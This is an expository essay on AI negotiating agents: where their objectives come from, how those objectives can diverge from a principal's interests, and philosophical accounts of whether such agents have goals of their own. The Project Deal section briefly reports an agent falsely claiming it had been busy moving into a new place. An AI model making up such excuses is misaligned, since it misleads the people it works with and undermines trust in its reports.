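# Whether AI negotiating agents have goals of their own, and how their objectives shape their bargaining

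## What an AI negotiating agent is and where its objective comes from

An AI negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains on behalf of a person or an organisation. For example, a manufacturer that buys pallets from two hundred small suppliers can have an agent trade offers with each supplier over price, delivery and payment until the two sides sign or give up. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the term Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use in *The Coasean Singularity?* for anyone who deploys an AI agent. The supplier is the counterpart, and it may negotiate through a person or its own program.

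Researchers built such negotiators long before the current generation of AI. Lin and Kraus's *Automated Negotiations* describes Diplomat, a 1980s program that played the board game Diplomacy against people, most of whom could not tell which player was the machine. By 2010 the field had a yearly contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Companies followed later, mostly with chatbots that negotiated small contracts purchasing staff had no time to handle.

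Each of these programs works towards an objective that a designer or a client chose, which people naturally call the agent's goal. A supplier may hear that the agent is looking for the best outcome for both sides, while the buyer hears that the same software is bargaining for every cent. We can't tell from either description what the software is optimising, or whether the preferences behind its offers are in any sense its own.

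### Offers, gains and five contracts

Two parties have a reason to negotiate when both could do better with a deal than without one but they disagree about which deal. The matters they bargain over, such as price, delivery date or notice period, are called issues, and an offer proposes a value for each issue. Under the common alternating-offers protocol, the party that receives an offer accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. *Negotiating Agents* (Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues, 2012) divides negotiation into four phases: private preparation, discussion without bids, bidding, and writing down and confirming the agreement.

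*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) defines a party's reservation value as the least favourable proposal that it still prefers to no agreement. A buyer who can get the same pallets next door for €10 has no reason to pay €10.50 here. A party's gain from a deal is how much better the deal is for it than no deal, measured in its own points. The buyer's and supplier's points are on separate scales, so a gain of 45 points for one need not be worth the same, in money or anything else, as a gain of 45 points for the other.

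Suppose that a buyer's agent and a supplier can sign one of five contracts.

| Contract | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Contracts that are better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | none |
| B | 75 | 30 | none |
| C | 55 | 45 | none |
| D | 48 | 47 | none |
| E | 40 | 40 | C and D |

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. A, B, C and D all meet this test. Compared with A, for instance, every deal that is better for the supplier is worse for the buyer. E fails because both parties would do better under either C or D. The test only rules out wasteful deals, so it can't be used to decide whether the supplier should get 5 points or 47.

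Both sides gain from all five contracts in the table, so every contract is "win-win", including E, which wastes value, and A, where the buyer gains 90 and the supplier gains 5. "The best outcome for both parties" sounds stricter, but its meaning depends on the rule used to choose among the contracts, and there are several rules that lead to different choices.

Why would anyone sign E? Mostly because neither side can see the table. The buyer knows its own column and has to guess at the supplier's. Jonker and colleagues quote the negotiation researcher Thompson, who reported in 2005 that fewer than 4 percent of managers reached win-win outcomes when put to the test, and that on issues where the two sides already agreed completely they failed to realise it half the time. ("Win-win" there must mean something stricter than "both gain", or the figure would be far higher.)

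The obvious remedy is disclosure, which means revealing private information to the counterpart, but it carries a risk. If the supplier reveals its priorities, for example by mentioning that slow delivery would save it a great deal, the two sides can look for a contract that trades delivery time against price. If the supplier also mentions that it would sign for almost any gain, the buyer can refuse everything except A. Jonker and colleagues call it generally unwise to reveal one's reservation price because an opponent who knows it can try to force exactly that outcome.

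A concession is a move to an offer that is worse for one's own side than one's previous offer. When the buyer's agent opens with A and then proposes B, it gives up 15 points and the supplier's gain rises by 25. If the buyer's agent moves from C to E, it also gives up 15 points, but the supplier loses 5, so a concession does not always benefit the other side. Jonker and colleagues adopt the common assumption that a rational negotiator opens with the offer best for itself and concedes towards its reservation value as the deadline approaches. An exchange usually lasts only about 5 to 30 moves, which provides little evidence of what the other side cares about.

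### A utility function filled in from the principal's answers

The oldest way to give an agent an objective is to write one down as arithmetic. A utility function assigns a number to every possible deal, and the agent ranks deals by that number. Jonker and colleagues use the standard simplification, in which the score of a deal is a weighted sum over its issues:

$$u(x) = w_1 e_1(x_1) + w_2 e_2(x_2) + \dots + w_n e_n(x_n)$$

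Here $x_i$ is what the deal specifies on issue $i$, $e_i$ converts that into a mark, and the weight $w_i$ reflects how much the issue matters. Suppose the buyer in the example gives weights of 0.4 to price, 0.4 to delivery and 0.2 to payment terms. Contract A earns marks of 90, 100 and 95, for a total of 36 + 40 + 19 = 95. Contract E has the lowest price of the five and the slowest delivery, and its marks of 100, 0 and 25 give a total of 45. If walking away is worth 5 on the same scale, the buyer gains 90 from A and 40 from E, as in the table.

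The result depends heavily on the weights, which come from what the principal tells the designer. Contract B earns 80 on every issue, so it scores 80 whatever the weights are. If a buyer overstates the importance of price and the designer turns the buyer's answers into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent scores E at 82.5 and prefers it to B. On the buyer's true weights, E scores 35 points lower than B.

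Pactum, whose software negotiates supplier contracts for Walmart and other companies, is the clearest commercial example of an agent that gets its objective from its client. According to Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, the client tells Pactum's negotiation experts what terms it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade against each other, and what the software must never agree to. The chatbot then asks the supplier about its preferences and looks for the deal with the most overall value for the client "while trying to give the vendor a satisfactory deal too." Kahn describes targets, trade-offs and red lines but no formula, so the example shows where the objective comes from more clearly than what mathematical form it takes. CWI's *Negotiating with a robot* notes that Walmart uses the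 chatbot to buy items such as office supplies and shopping carts, not the goods on its shelves.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes trade-offs used at Walmart and at the shipping company Maersk. A business unit might accept paying a supplier earlier in return for a discount, or offer 60 days' written notice in place of a clause that lets the buyer end the contract at will. Managers define these trade-offs beforehand, and they become part of the programming. The article goes too far when it calls the results deterministic and concludes that surprises are impossible. Fixed rules remove chance from the software, but the results can still be unexpected if a manager forgot to mention delivery.

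What counts as "satisfactory" in Kahn's description also depends on whether the agent's objective is one-sided or joint. An agent with a one-sided objective tries to get the most for its principal and counts the counterpart's gain only as far as needed to get a signature. Contract A is satisfactory in that sense if the supplier will sign for 5 points. An agent with a joint objective counts the counterpart's gain for its own sake. Lin and Kraus make a similar distinction between cooperative agents, which maximise combined utility, and non-cooperative agents, which maximise their own utility regardless of the other side's. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* similarly contrasts systems built around some global utility, such as machines sharing out tasks, with agents that serve distinct parties and have no such common measure in their design. In this literature,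 an agent's "own" utility means numbers that somebody supplied to the program. The further claim that the agent has a stake in those numbers would need a separate argument.

### A reward used in training

A designer can also let the agent learn how to negotiate. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a rule that gives the agent a number, called the reward, at the end of each practice negotiation. If the reward is the buyer's gain, the agent gets 90 for signing A, 75 for signing B and 0 for walking away. The agent plays many thousands of these negotiations, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the agent's internal settings to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. The agent develops a bargaining style through this training, without anyone telling it when to concede.

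The agent's style also depends on the suppliers it trains against. Suppose the agent makes a single offer, and the suppliers always accept B but accept A only some of the time. Offering A earns 90 multiplied by the chance of acceptance, so it beats the certain 75 from B only when that chance is above 75/90, or about 83 percent. If the suppliers accept A nine times in ten, the agent will learn to insist on A, for an average of 81. If they accept it half the time, A averages only 45 and the agent will learn to offer B. Both agents are trained on the same reward, but an observer who met only the finished agents might well conclude that one was greedy and the other considerate.

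A trained agent does not necessarily contain a table of scores that someone could read. The reward shaped the agent during training, leaving it with tendencies that earned reward against the opponents it trained against. With a new kind of supplier, those tendencies can produce behaviour that training would not have rewarded.

Products that start from a client's answers can also involve some learning of this general sort. Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Kahn that the system "tries different strategies and tactics and gets better with each subsequent negotiation." Any system that improves needs some measure of a better result, and whoever picks that measure is setting an objective, even if it doesn't appear in the client's questionnaire.

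### Instructions to a language model

A large language model is a program trained to continue text and then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To turn one into a negotiator, the principal or the designer describes in ordinary words what it should achieve. This is convenient because nobody has to assign weights to anything. But the model's earlier training, which included rewards, has already given it habits of politeness, compromise and storytelling that the principal did not choose, and the written instructions are added on top of these.

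The best-documented case with real goods and money is Anthropic's internal pilot, *Project Deal* (2026). The company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The agents then haggled with one another on the company's messaging platform without human intervention and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees brought in the objects and exchanged them.

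Some participants had asked for hard bargaining ("lowball at first") and others for friendliness, but these instructions made little difference to prices. Sellers whose agents had aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item. However, they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after controlling for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either. The choice of model mattered more. In the parallel runs of the market, where the median price was $12, the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

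This is limited evidence, because the participants were colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls, and a pilot of this size could miss a modest effect of the instructions. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy, the agent adopted it. But instructions to be tough had no clear effect on prices, which a principal who had read only the prompt would not have expected. Another agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, apologised for a late reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human being online.

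### The principal's interests and the agent's objectives

A question about what an agent wants can refer to any of four things, which can differ in practice. The principal's interests are what would actually make the principal better off. The specified objective is the goal that the designer or principal gave the agent, as a utility function, a training reward or an instruction. The professed objective is the goal that the agent, or the company selling it, tells others the agent is pursuing. The effective objective is the goal that best predicts the agent's choices across different circumstances.

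Suppose the manufacturer in the example tells a language-model agent to get the lowest unit price. The agent greets the supplier and writes that it hopes to find the best outcome for both of them. The supplier opens by proposing D, the contract it likes most, and the agent accepts.

The manufacturer's interests favour A, which is worth 90 points to it. The specified objective favours E, which has the lowest price but is the worst of the five for the manufacturer. This mismatch arose because the buyer left delivery out of the objective, not because anyone misbehaved. Shahidi and colleagues attribute such failures to two causes: a principal may be unable to state its preferences fully or consistently, and an agent may misread the preferences it is given. They expect the problem to grow with the number of things a principal cares about, so it should be easier to instruct an agent to sell a house,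 where price and speed matter most, than to buy one. In Project Deal, an agent matched its principal's taste exactly but bought him a snowboard he didn't need, identical to the one he already owned.

The way a vendor charges can widen this gap. Kahn reported in 2021 that the fee for one of Pactum's licences included 25 percent of the client's first-year gains. A vendor paid this way has a reason to make first-year savings the agent's target, while a manufacturer that expects to buy pallets for ten years may care just as much whether the supplier is still in business in year five.

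The agent signed D, though its instructions pointed to E, so the specified objective does not predict its choice, and one signed deal is not enough to show what would. The agent may favour nearly equal gains, since D splits them 48 to 47, or it may accept any first offer that beats walking away. A tester could distinguish these by having the supplier open with C. An agent that favours equal gains would counter with D or E, while one that takes the first acceptable offer would sign C. If this agent signs C, and also signs B when the tester opens with B, then its effective objective is to close quickly, whatever the prompt contains. That habit is bad for the manufacturer, which gets 48 points from D when 90 were available.

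The objective professed in the greeting differs from the specified one, because the instruction mentions price but not the supplier. It also differs from the effective one. A tester could check this by opening with A, which the agent would sign immediately, leaving the supplier with 5 points. Finally, it differs from the manufacturer's interests, which depend only on the buyer's column, although a warm greeting might still serve those interests if it made suppliers quicker to agree.

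A gap between two of these does not always hurt the principal. Suppose a different model gets the same careless instruction about unit price but asks about delivery anyway, because competent buyers in the text it learned from usually do, and steers the talks towards A. Its effective objective then differs from the specified one but is closer to what the manufacturer needed.

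## What it takes for a system to have preferences and goals

Observers use an effective objective to predict what a system will do. If a negotiating agent signs the first contract that is better than no deal, an observer can predict its next move by treating it as though it wanted to close quickly, whether or not it actually wants anything. Philosophers disagree about what else, if anything, a system needs in order to have wants, and some think that being predictable in this way is enough.

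Three examples help show how their views differ. The first is a script on a supplier's website that answers every enquiry with an offer of 5 percent off the list price. The second is the manufacturer's utility-function agent, which scores each contract with weights of 0.4 for price, 0.4 for delivery and 0.2 for payment terms. The third is a language-model agent with a written instruction to get the manufacturer a good deal. A preference ranks one option above another, and a goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about. A negotiator that prefers contract A to every other and acts on that preference has signing A as its goal.

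### Consistent choice

Economists usually treat preference as a pattern in choices that is complete and transitive. The pattern is complete if, for any two contracts, the system ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever the system ranks contract A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.

For a finite list of contracts, these conditions guarantee that a utility function exists. One such function scores each contract by the number of contracts on the list, itself included, that it ranks at least as high as. If a negotiator ranks the five contracts in the order A, B, C, D, E, A scores 5, B scores 4, and so on down to 1 for E. Transitivity ensures that a higher-ranked contract gets a higher score. If the negotiator ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can work, because A's score would have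 to be larger than itself.

These scores only rank the options. To infer that the buyer gains 90 from A and 75 from B, an observer needs to see it choose between gambles. If reaching no deal is worth 0, a buyer with those gains is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 75/90 chance of A and no deal otherwise.

A great advantage of the account is that it needs only choices, which anyone can observe. It also explains why cyclic preferences are a problem. A negotiator with such preferences that holds contract A will pay a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has the contract it started with and has lost three fees.

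However, almost any behaviour maximises some function. The discount script maximises one that gives 1 to quoting 5 percent and 0 to everything else. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so is optimal for reducing the flow of water. Even a preference cycle disappears if the observer counts "C when the alternative is A" as a different option from "C when the alternative is B".

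A defender of this account can reply that the observer should fix the description of the options beforehand and then offer the agent new sets of options. If contracts may differ only in price, delivery and payment, a language-model agent fails the test when it picks B over D on Monday and then, after a friendlier greeting, D over B on Tuesday. This lets the account rule out some patterns of choice again. But the restriction comes from the observer's sense of what a negotiator could reasonably care about, not from completeness and transitivity.

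### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1981 that if people can predict a thing's behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, then it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Dennett called treating a system this way the intentional stance, and the wider family of views is known as interpretationism. A system can meet this standard without being conscious and without having a particular internal part that corresponds to the desire.

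The argument for this view starts from how people attribute wants to one another. They can learn that a colleague wants a window seat without examining her brain. The stance also makes behaviour easier to predict. Someone who knows only that the utility-function agent wants fast delivery can predict, without reading its code, that it will pay extra for it. *AI Wellbeing* describes a language-model agent in Smallville, a simulated town, that visited every resident to invite them to a party and ask what activities they would like. Saying that the agent wants the party to go well summarises this behaviour far better than listing its actions.

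Critics find the standard too easy to meet. Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) describes Ned Block's imaginary machine of 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Block devised it as an objection to the Turing test, but it also applies here, because the machine would bargain as if it wanted a low price while only retrieving stored replies. An interpretationist can accept that the machine has desires, or can point out that no real system works that way. Millière and Buckner note that language models do memorise some text, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce sentences absent from their training data.

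The discount script is an easier case. Saying that it wants to give 5 percent off doesn't help us predict anything more than saying that it prints "5 percent", so an interpretationist has no reason to attribute a desire to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the agent's message "€10.50 per pallet" isn't literally an offer, though the supplier would presumably still treat it as one. By contrast, Lederman and Mahowald, in a 2024 proposal discussed by Millière and Buckner, hold that a model has intentions if attributing them to it gives the most tractable explanation of what it does.

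### An internal state that causes choice

Two negotiators can make the same offers for different reasons, and some philosophers think those reasons help determine whether a negotiator has preferences. On a representationalist account, a preference is an internal state that represents an outcome and helps cause choices that lead to it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation.

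Millière and Buckner hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. To test whether a language-model agent represents its buyer's price limit, a researcher would record the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in many negotiations with different limits. She would then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the limit from the activations. If the probe succeeded, it would show only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the agent uses it, she would have to alter the activations so that the probe reads €9 instead of €11, and check whether the agent's offers drop accordingly.

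The utility-function agent meets the standard, and no such investigation is needed to show it. Its stored score for each contract carries information about delivery and price, and changing a weight changes the offers. The script stores a discount but does not rank outcomes.

Language models' answers vary with the wording of a prompt, which makes it doubtful that they have the stable states people mean by beliefs and desires. Probes are fragile too. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to detect true statements, and that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* objects that such tools face "ecological worries" even in paradigm cases and proposes starting with the system's behaviour. David Chalmers's answer, as Millière and Buckner present it, is to look for "generalized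 propositional attitudes", states that explain much of what beliefs and desires explain but lack some features of the human versions. This standard is easier to meet, but researchers would still have to find such states.

### What the system is for

A goal could also come from a system's history. The heart is for pumping blood because natural selection favored hearts for doing so, and a corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it for that. On this account, a negotiator's goal is whatever its designers built it to achieve or its training selected it for.

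This view is attractive because it explains how a system can fail. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog's brain state whose function is to detect flies. When a bee triggers it, the state has misfired, and this counts as a mistake only because of that function. Similarly, when a buyer overstates the importance of price, the utility-function agent can end up preferring E to B. On a pure choice account, the agent simply prefers E. On the design account, we can also say that the agent has gone wrong, because it was built to serve the buyer.

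A system's history often fits more than one goal, though. A learning agent trained with suppliers who always accept B, and who accept A half the time, earns its best reward by offering B. "Get the buyer a large gain" and "offer B" both fit that training. Millière and Buckner describe a further mistake people make about language models, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model only predicts words because it learned by predicting the next word. This treats the training objective as a full description of the resulting system, and it overlooks later training on other objectives.

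A defender can say that the designer's intentions decide the first kind of case and that later training adds new functions in the second. On this view, all three systems have goals, even the script, which exists to offer discounts. The language-model agent has several, including continuing text plausibly, being helpful and getting the manufacturer a good deal, and its history doesn't determine which one prevails when they conflict.

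### Feeling

On the most demanding account, a system wants something only if it can feel satisfaction or frustration, because a want has to matter to whoever has it. If the utility-function agent finishes with E instead of A, the result is worth 50 points less to the manufacturer, but nothing has gone badly for the agent itself.

One objection to the view that preferences and goals require feeling is that knowing whether an agent feels anything doesn't help predict its offers. Another is that people keep their preferences while fast asleep, and firms have goals but feel nothing. Defenders of the view reply that a sleeping person still has the capacity to feel, and that a firm's goals are shorthand for the goals of the people who run it.

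An agent's bargaining style is poor evidence of what it wants or feels, because a prompt can produce that style. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of language-model agents haggle over 350 consumer products after telling each one to display anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, or giving it no emotion. Buyers told to display anger closed 0.39 percent of deals, while those told to display happiness closed 28.91 percent. In half of the set-ups the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so agents that followed their instructions could not have agreed. Buyers told to display fear closed few deals but got average discounts of 17.4 percent, against 10.1 percent for those told to display happiness. Luca and colleagues treat the emotions as experimental settings and do not claim that the models feel anything.

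Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think only living bodies can be conscious. Others say the models lack parts that leading theories require, such as feedback loops within the network, but think engineers could add them. However, Millière and Buckner also cite a survey in which 67 percent of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

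| Account | Discount script | Utility-function agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choice | Yes, trivially | Yes | If its choices survive rewording |
| Intentional stance | No | Yes | Yes, where the stance predicts well |
| Internal state that causes choice | No | Yes | Unsettled |
| Design or training | Yes | Yes | Yes, several goals |
| Feeling | No | No | Probably not |

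The classification of the utility-function agent varies least, because it meets every requirement except feeling. The system that produces the most fluent statements about wanting things is the hardest to classify.

### A character who wants things

One difficulty is deciding whether the question is about the language model or the character it plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a language model as producing the words of a character. If the character is a tough buyer, it makes sense to say that the buyer wants a low price, just as we can say that Macbeth wants the crown without implying that the actor does. This framing lets people talk about desires and goals, which they need to do to predict the conversation, without attributing a human psychology to the underlying system.

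They add that a language model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one part in advance. At each point in a conversation, it maintains what they call a superposition of simulacra, a probability distribution over all the characters who could have spoken the words so far. The greeting "I hope we can find the best outcome for both of us" could come from a considerate buyer or from a shrewd one who opens warmly. The model does not settle on either until the conversation rules one of them out.

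Suppose a buyer's agent writes that it has a firm limit it cannot disclose, but its prompt contains no limit. If a tester rewinds the conversation to that message, asks for the limit, and generates the reply twenty times, the agent may name €10 in some branches and €11 in others. In that case the supplier had no hidden limit to discover, even though in any single branch the agent seems to have had one all along.

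Dung and Thormann (2026) call philosophers "inflationists" if they give mental states a key role in explaining what language models can do. One inflationist reply accepts the characters but draws a different conclusion from them. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, a philosopher signing as Simon, evidently Simon Goldstein, says that he and Harvey Lederman regard each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He attributes a similar position to Chalmers. He suggests that it is a mistake to look for a single set of desires for the whole model.

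The single conversation is a natural unit for negotiation. A manufacturer that bargains with two hundred suppliers would then have two hundred negotiators. It cares what happens in each exchange, and it can ask what the agent there is after without deciding what the model wants in general. The reply is weaker when a conversation is rewound and rerun and the branches go in different directions, because even one conversation then lacks a fixed goal at the point of branching. A tester can measure how often this happens. Where the prompt states the goal clearly and the branches agree, the role-play view and Goldstein's view lead to the same predictions about the next offer, but they differ over whether a character is real enough to have desires.

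### Changing the payoffs

Kenton and colleagues distinguish a system that pursues an outcome from one that merely produces it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices for profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock stuck in a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

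Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and stepping left finds it with probability 0.30. Anyone who watches the mouse step right a hundred times can't tell whether it is looking for cheese or just likes going right. Now the experimenter makes the cheese 90 percent likely to be on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this. The two probabilities trade places, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left.

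A tester can run the same experiment with the five contracts. So that bargaining skill doesn't affect the result, the tester shows the agent both columns of gains, lets it name any contract and has the supplier sign it. Four imaginary agents would choose by different rules: one seeks the buyer's gain, one seeks the largest total (adding the two columns as if their points were comparable), one always asks for A, and one takes the first contract on the list.

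| Change to the original table | Seeks buyer's gain | Seeks total gain | Always asks for A | Takes first on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | A | A |
| Buyer's gain from A falls from 90 to 50 | B | B | A | A |
| Supplier's gain from A rises from 5 to 25 | A | A | A | A |
| List runs from E to A | A | B | A | E |

With the original table, three of the four agents choose A, so the observer learns little. Cutting the buyer's gain identifies the agent that responds to the cut. Raising the supplier's gain changes the choice of only the agent that adds the two columns, because A's total rises from 95 to 115 and overtakes B's 105. Reversing the list changes no payoffs, so an agent that then changes its choice is responding to the order of the list.

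The discount script fails every version of this test. The utility-function agent adapts to some changes but not others. If the supplier rewrites A so that delivery is slow, A's mark for delivery drops from 100 to 0 and its score from 95 to 55. Walking away scores 5, so A's gain over walking away is now 50, and the agent switches to B. If instead the contract stays the same but the manufacturer's loading dock closes, fast delivery is no use to anyone. The agent still keeps asking for A unless somebody edits the weights, because the manufacturer's welfare affects it only through the score.

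Whether a learning system counts as an agent can depend on whether its training process is considered part of it. An agent that trained with suppliers who nearly always accepted A will insist on A. If suppliers start to accept A only half the time, B would earn more, but an agent that has stopped learning will keep insisting on A. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most learned policies are not agents under their definition once they are frozen, but that the training process that would produce a new policy is. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adjust, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. In their view, much of the goal-directedness of simple systems comes from the process that creates them.

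A language model's settings are also fixed while it negotiates. Unlike the thermostat, though, it may change its offer within the same conversation if a tester tells it that A now means slow delivery. Whether it does has to be tested. Project Deal gives a slight reason for doubt, since an instruction to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices there, but that instruction changed the bargaining style, not the payoffs.

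However many times the tester runs it, the test cannot rule out Block's database, which could contain the right reply to every change the tester thinks of. The test does exclude the accidental optimum, which was the weak point of the consistent-choice account, and it doesn't require anyone to look inside the system.

### How hard language models try

Whether an agent responds to a goal at all is a different matter from how much effort it puts in. An agent that misses a good contract may lack the skill to find it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

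$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the system's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of choosing at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full effort and 0 means no better than chance.

Choosing at random among the five contracts earns the buyer an average of 61.6 points. If separate tests show that an agent can get A, then $R_{\text{full}}$ is 90. An agent that always settles for B scores (75 − 61.6) / (90 − 61.6), or about 0.47. One that always signs D scores about −0.48, so it does worse for this buyer than choosing at random.

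Everitt and colleagues tested models on tasks with toy blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had random error, so a careful builder would measure several times. They also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random mishaps and irrelevant Wikipedia passages as distractions.

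Most models performed below their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects the model and not only the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when the prompt called the answer unimportant, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

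Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models well behind current ones, and they left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's responses. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a negotiator running today. The distinction between inability and lack of effort is still useful, because a purchasing manager who sees a poor contract would like to know whether the agent couldn't find a better one or didn't look. A model with a low score may also still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measured effort towards the goal in the prompt, and they point out that training may have given models other goals, such as short answers and quick completion. An agent that scores 0.47 on the buyer's gain might score much higher on finishing promptly.

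*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to the environment with probes of a model's activations. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. Harder tasks affected it, as did goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. In a negotiation, such a cue might be a "target price" in the supplier's message that belongs to another product. A tester who changes only the payoffs would miss this weakness.

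### From passing the test to having a goal

Suppose that a language-model negotiator does pass, over many changes and with irrelevant cues thrown in. The argument that it has a goal then runs like this:

1. When the payoffs change and the negotiator learns of it, its offers change to match.
2. The change comes from the negotiator itself.
3. A system that adapts in this way over many changes is best predicted as pursuing the payoff.
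4. A system that is best predicted as pursuing a payoff has that payoff as a goal.

It follows that the negotiator has the payoff as a goal.

Interpretationists accept the whole argument and think the test provides the right kind of evidence. Someone who equates preference with consistent choice can also accept the argument, but on that view the test is stricter than necessary, because a fixed and consistent ranking is enough for preference.

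On the role-play view, the weak step is the claim that the change comes from the negotiator. If "the negotiator" means the language model, then the change was in a character's conduct, and the same model would play a spendthrift just as readily. Goldstein and Lederman can defend the claim by using "the negotiator" to mean the agent in this one conversation. The claim also fails for a thermostat or a frozen policy, because the designer or the training process does the adapting.

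Defenders of the other accounts deny that a system has a goal just because attributing that goal predicts its behaviour. Representationalists regard passing the test as good evidence of an internal state that causes the offers, but they don't attribute a goal until someone finds that state, because a giant database could also pass. A defender of the design account can say that prediction picks out the wrong goal. If an agent instructed to get the lowest price signs whatever deal comes first, "it wants to finish" predicts its behaviour best, but on the design account its goal is still a low price, which it pursues badly.

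Those who require feeling can reject the same move, or they can accept the word "goal" and object only when someone concludes that the negotiator wants the deal. Patrick Butlin also distinguishes having goals from having desires, but without relying on feeling. As Millière and Buckner summarise his 2025 account, a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions for their value in achieving a goal, and many language-model agents arguably qualify. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents get their goals from designers, so Butlin can grant that a negotiator pursues a low price and still deny that it desires one.

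## Whether the preferences an agent acts on are its own

Butlin's reason for denying desires to most language-model agents is that they get their goals from designers. A buyer's agent may make every offer with a low price in mind even though only the manufacturer cares about the price. Whether the preference is the agent's own depends on what "own" means, and the word has at least five senses. A preference can be an agent's own because:

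- it guides the agent's choices
- it did not come from someone else
- it persists when the agent's instructions change
- satisfying it is good for the agent
- the agent can revise or reject it

Suppose four negotiators all try to get cheap pallets: a lawyer working for a manufacturer, the manufacturer itself, an agent whose utility function puts a large weight on price, and a language-model agent instructed to get the lowest price.

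| Is the preference for cheap pallets its own? | Lawyer | Company | Utility-function agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides its choices | Yes | Yes, through its staff | Yes | If its offers follow the instruction |
| Did not come from someone else | No | Depends on whether its owners and managers count as someone else | No | No |
| Persists when instructions change | No | Yes | No | No |
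| Satisfying it is good for the agent | Through her fee and reputation | Yes, if a company can be better off | No | In no way that anyone has identified |
| Can revise or reject it | Can object or resign | Yes, through its board | No | Can depart from it |

The lawyer would bargain just as hard for a high price if the supplier had hired her, but she still has preferences of her own. She wants to be home by six, for example, whoever the client is. The two preferences can conflict, since if she is in a hurry she may settle at half past five on terms she would have refused at three.

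The company scores well in the table even though it feels nothing. Its preference for cheap pallets lasts after the purchasing manager retires, and cheap pallets help it stay in business. The utility-function agent, by contrast, loses its old preference entirely once someone shifts the weight from price to delivery.

Project Deal shows that a preference about price hardly belongs to the language model itself. In two of the four runs of that market, Claude Opus 4.5 represented every buyer and every seller, so the same model haggled for both low and high prices in the same conversations. If the model has preferences of its own, in the way that a lawyer's wish to be home by six is the lawyer's rather than the client's, they must be about something other than price.

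### Goals that come from outside

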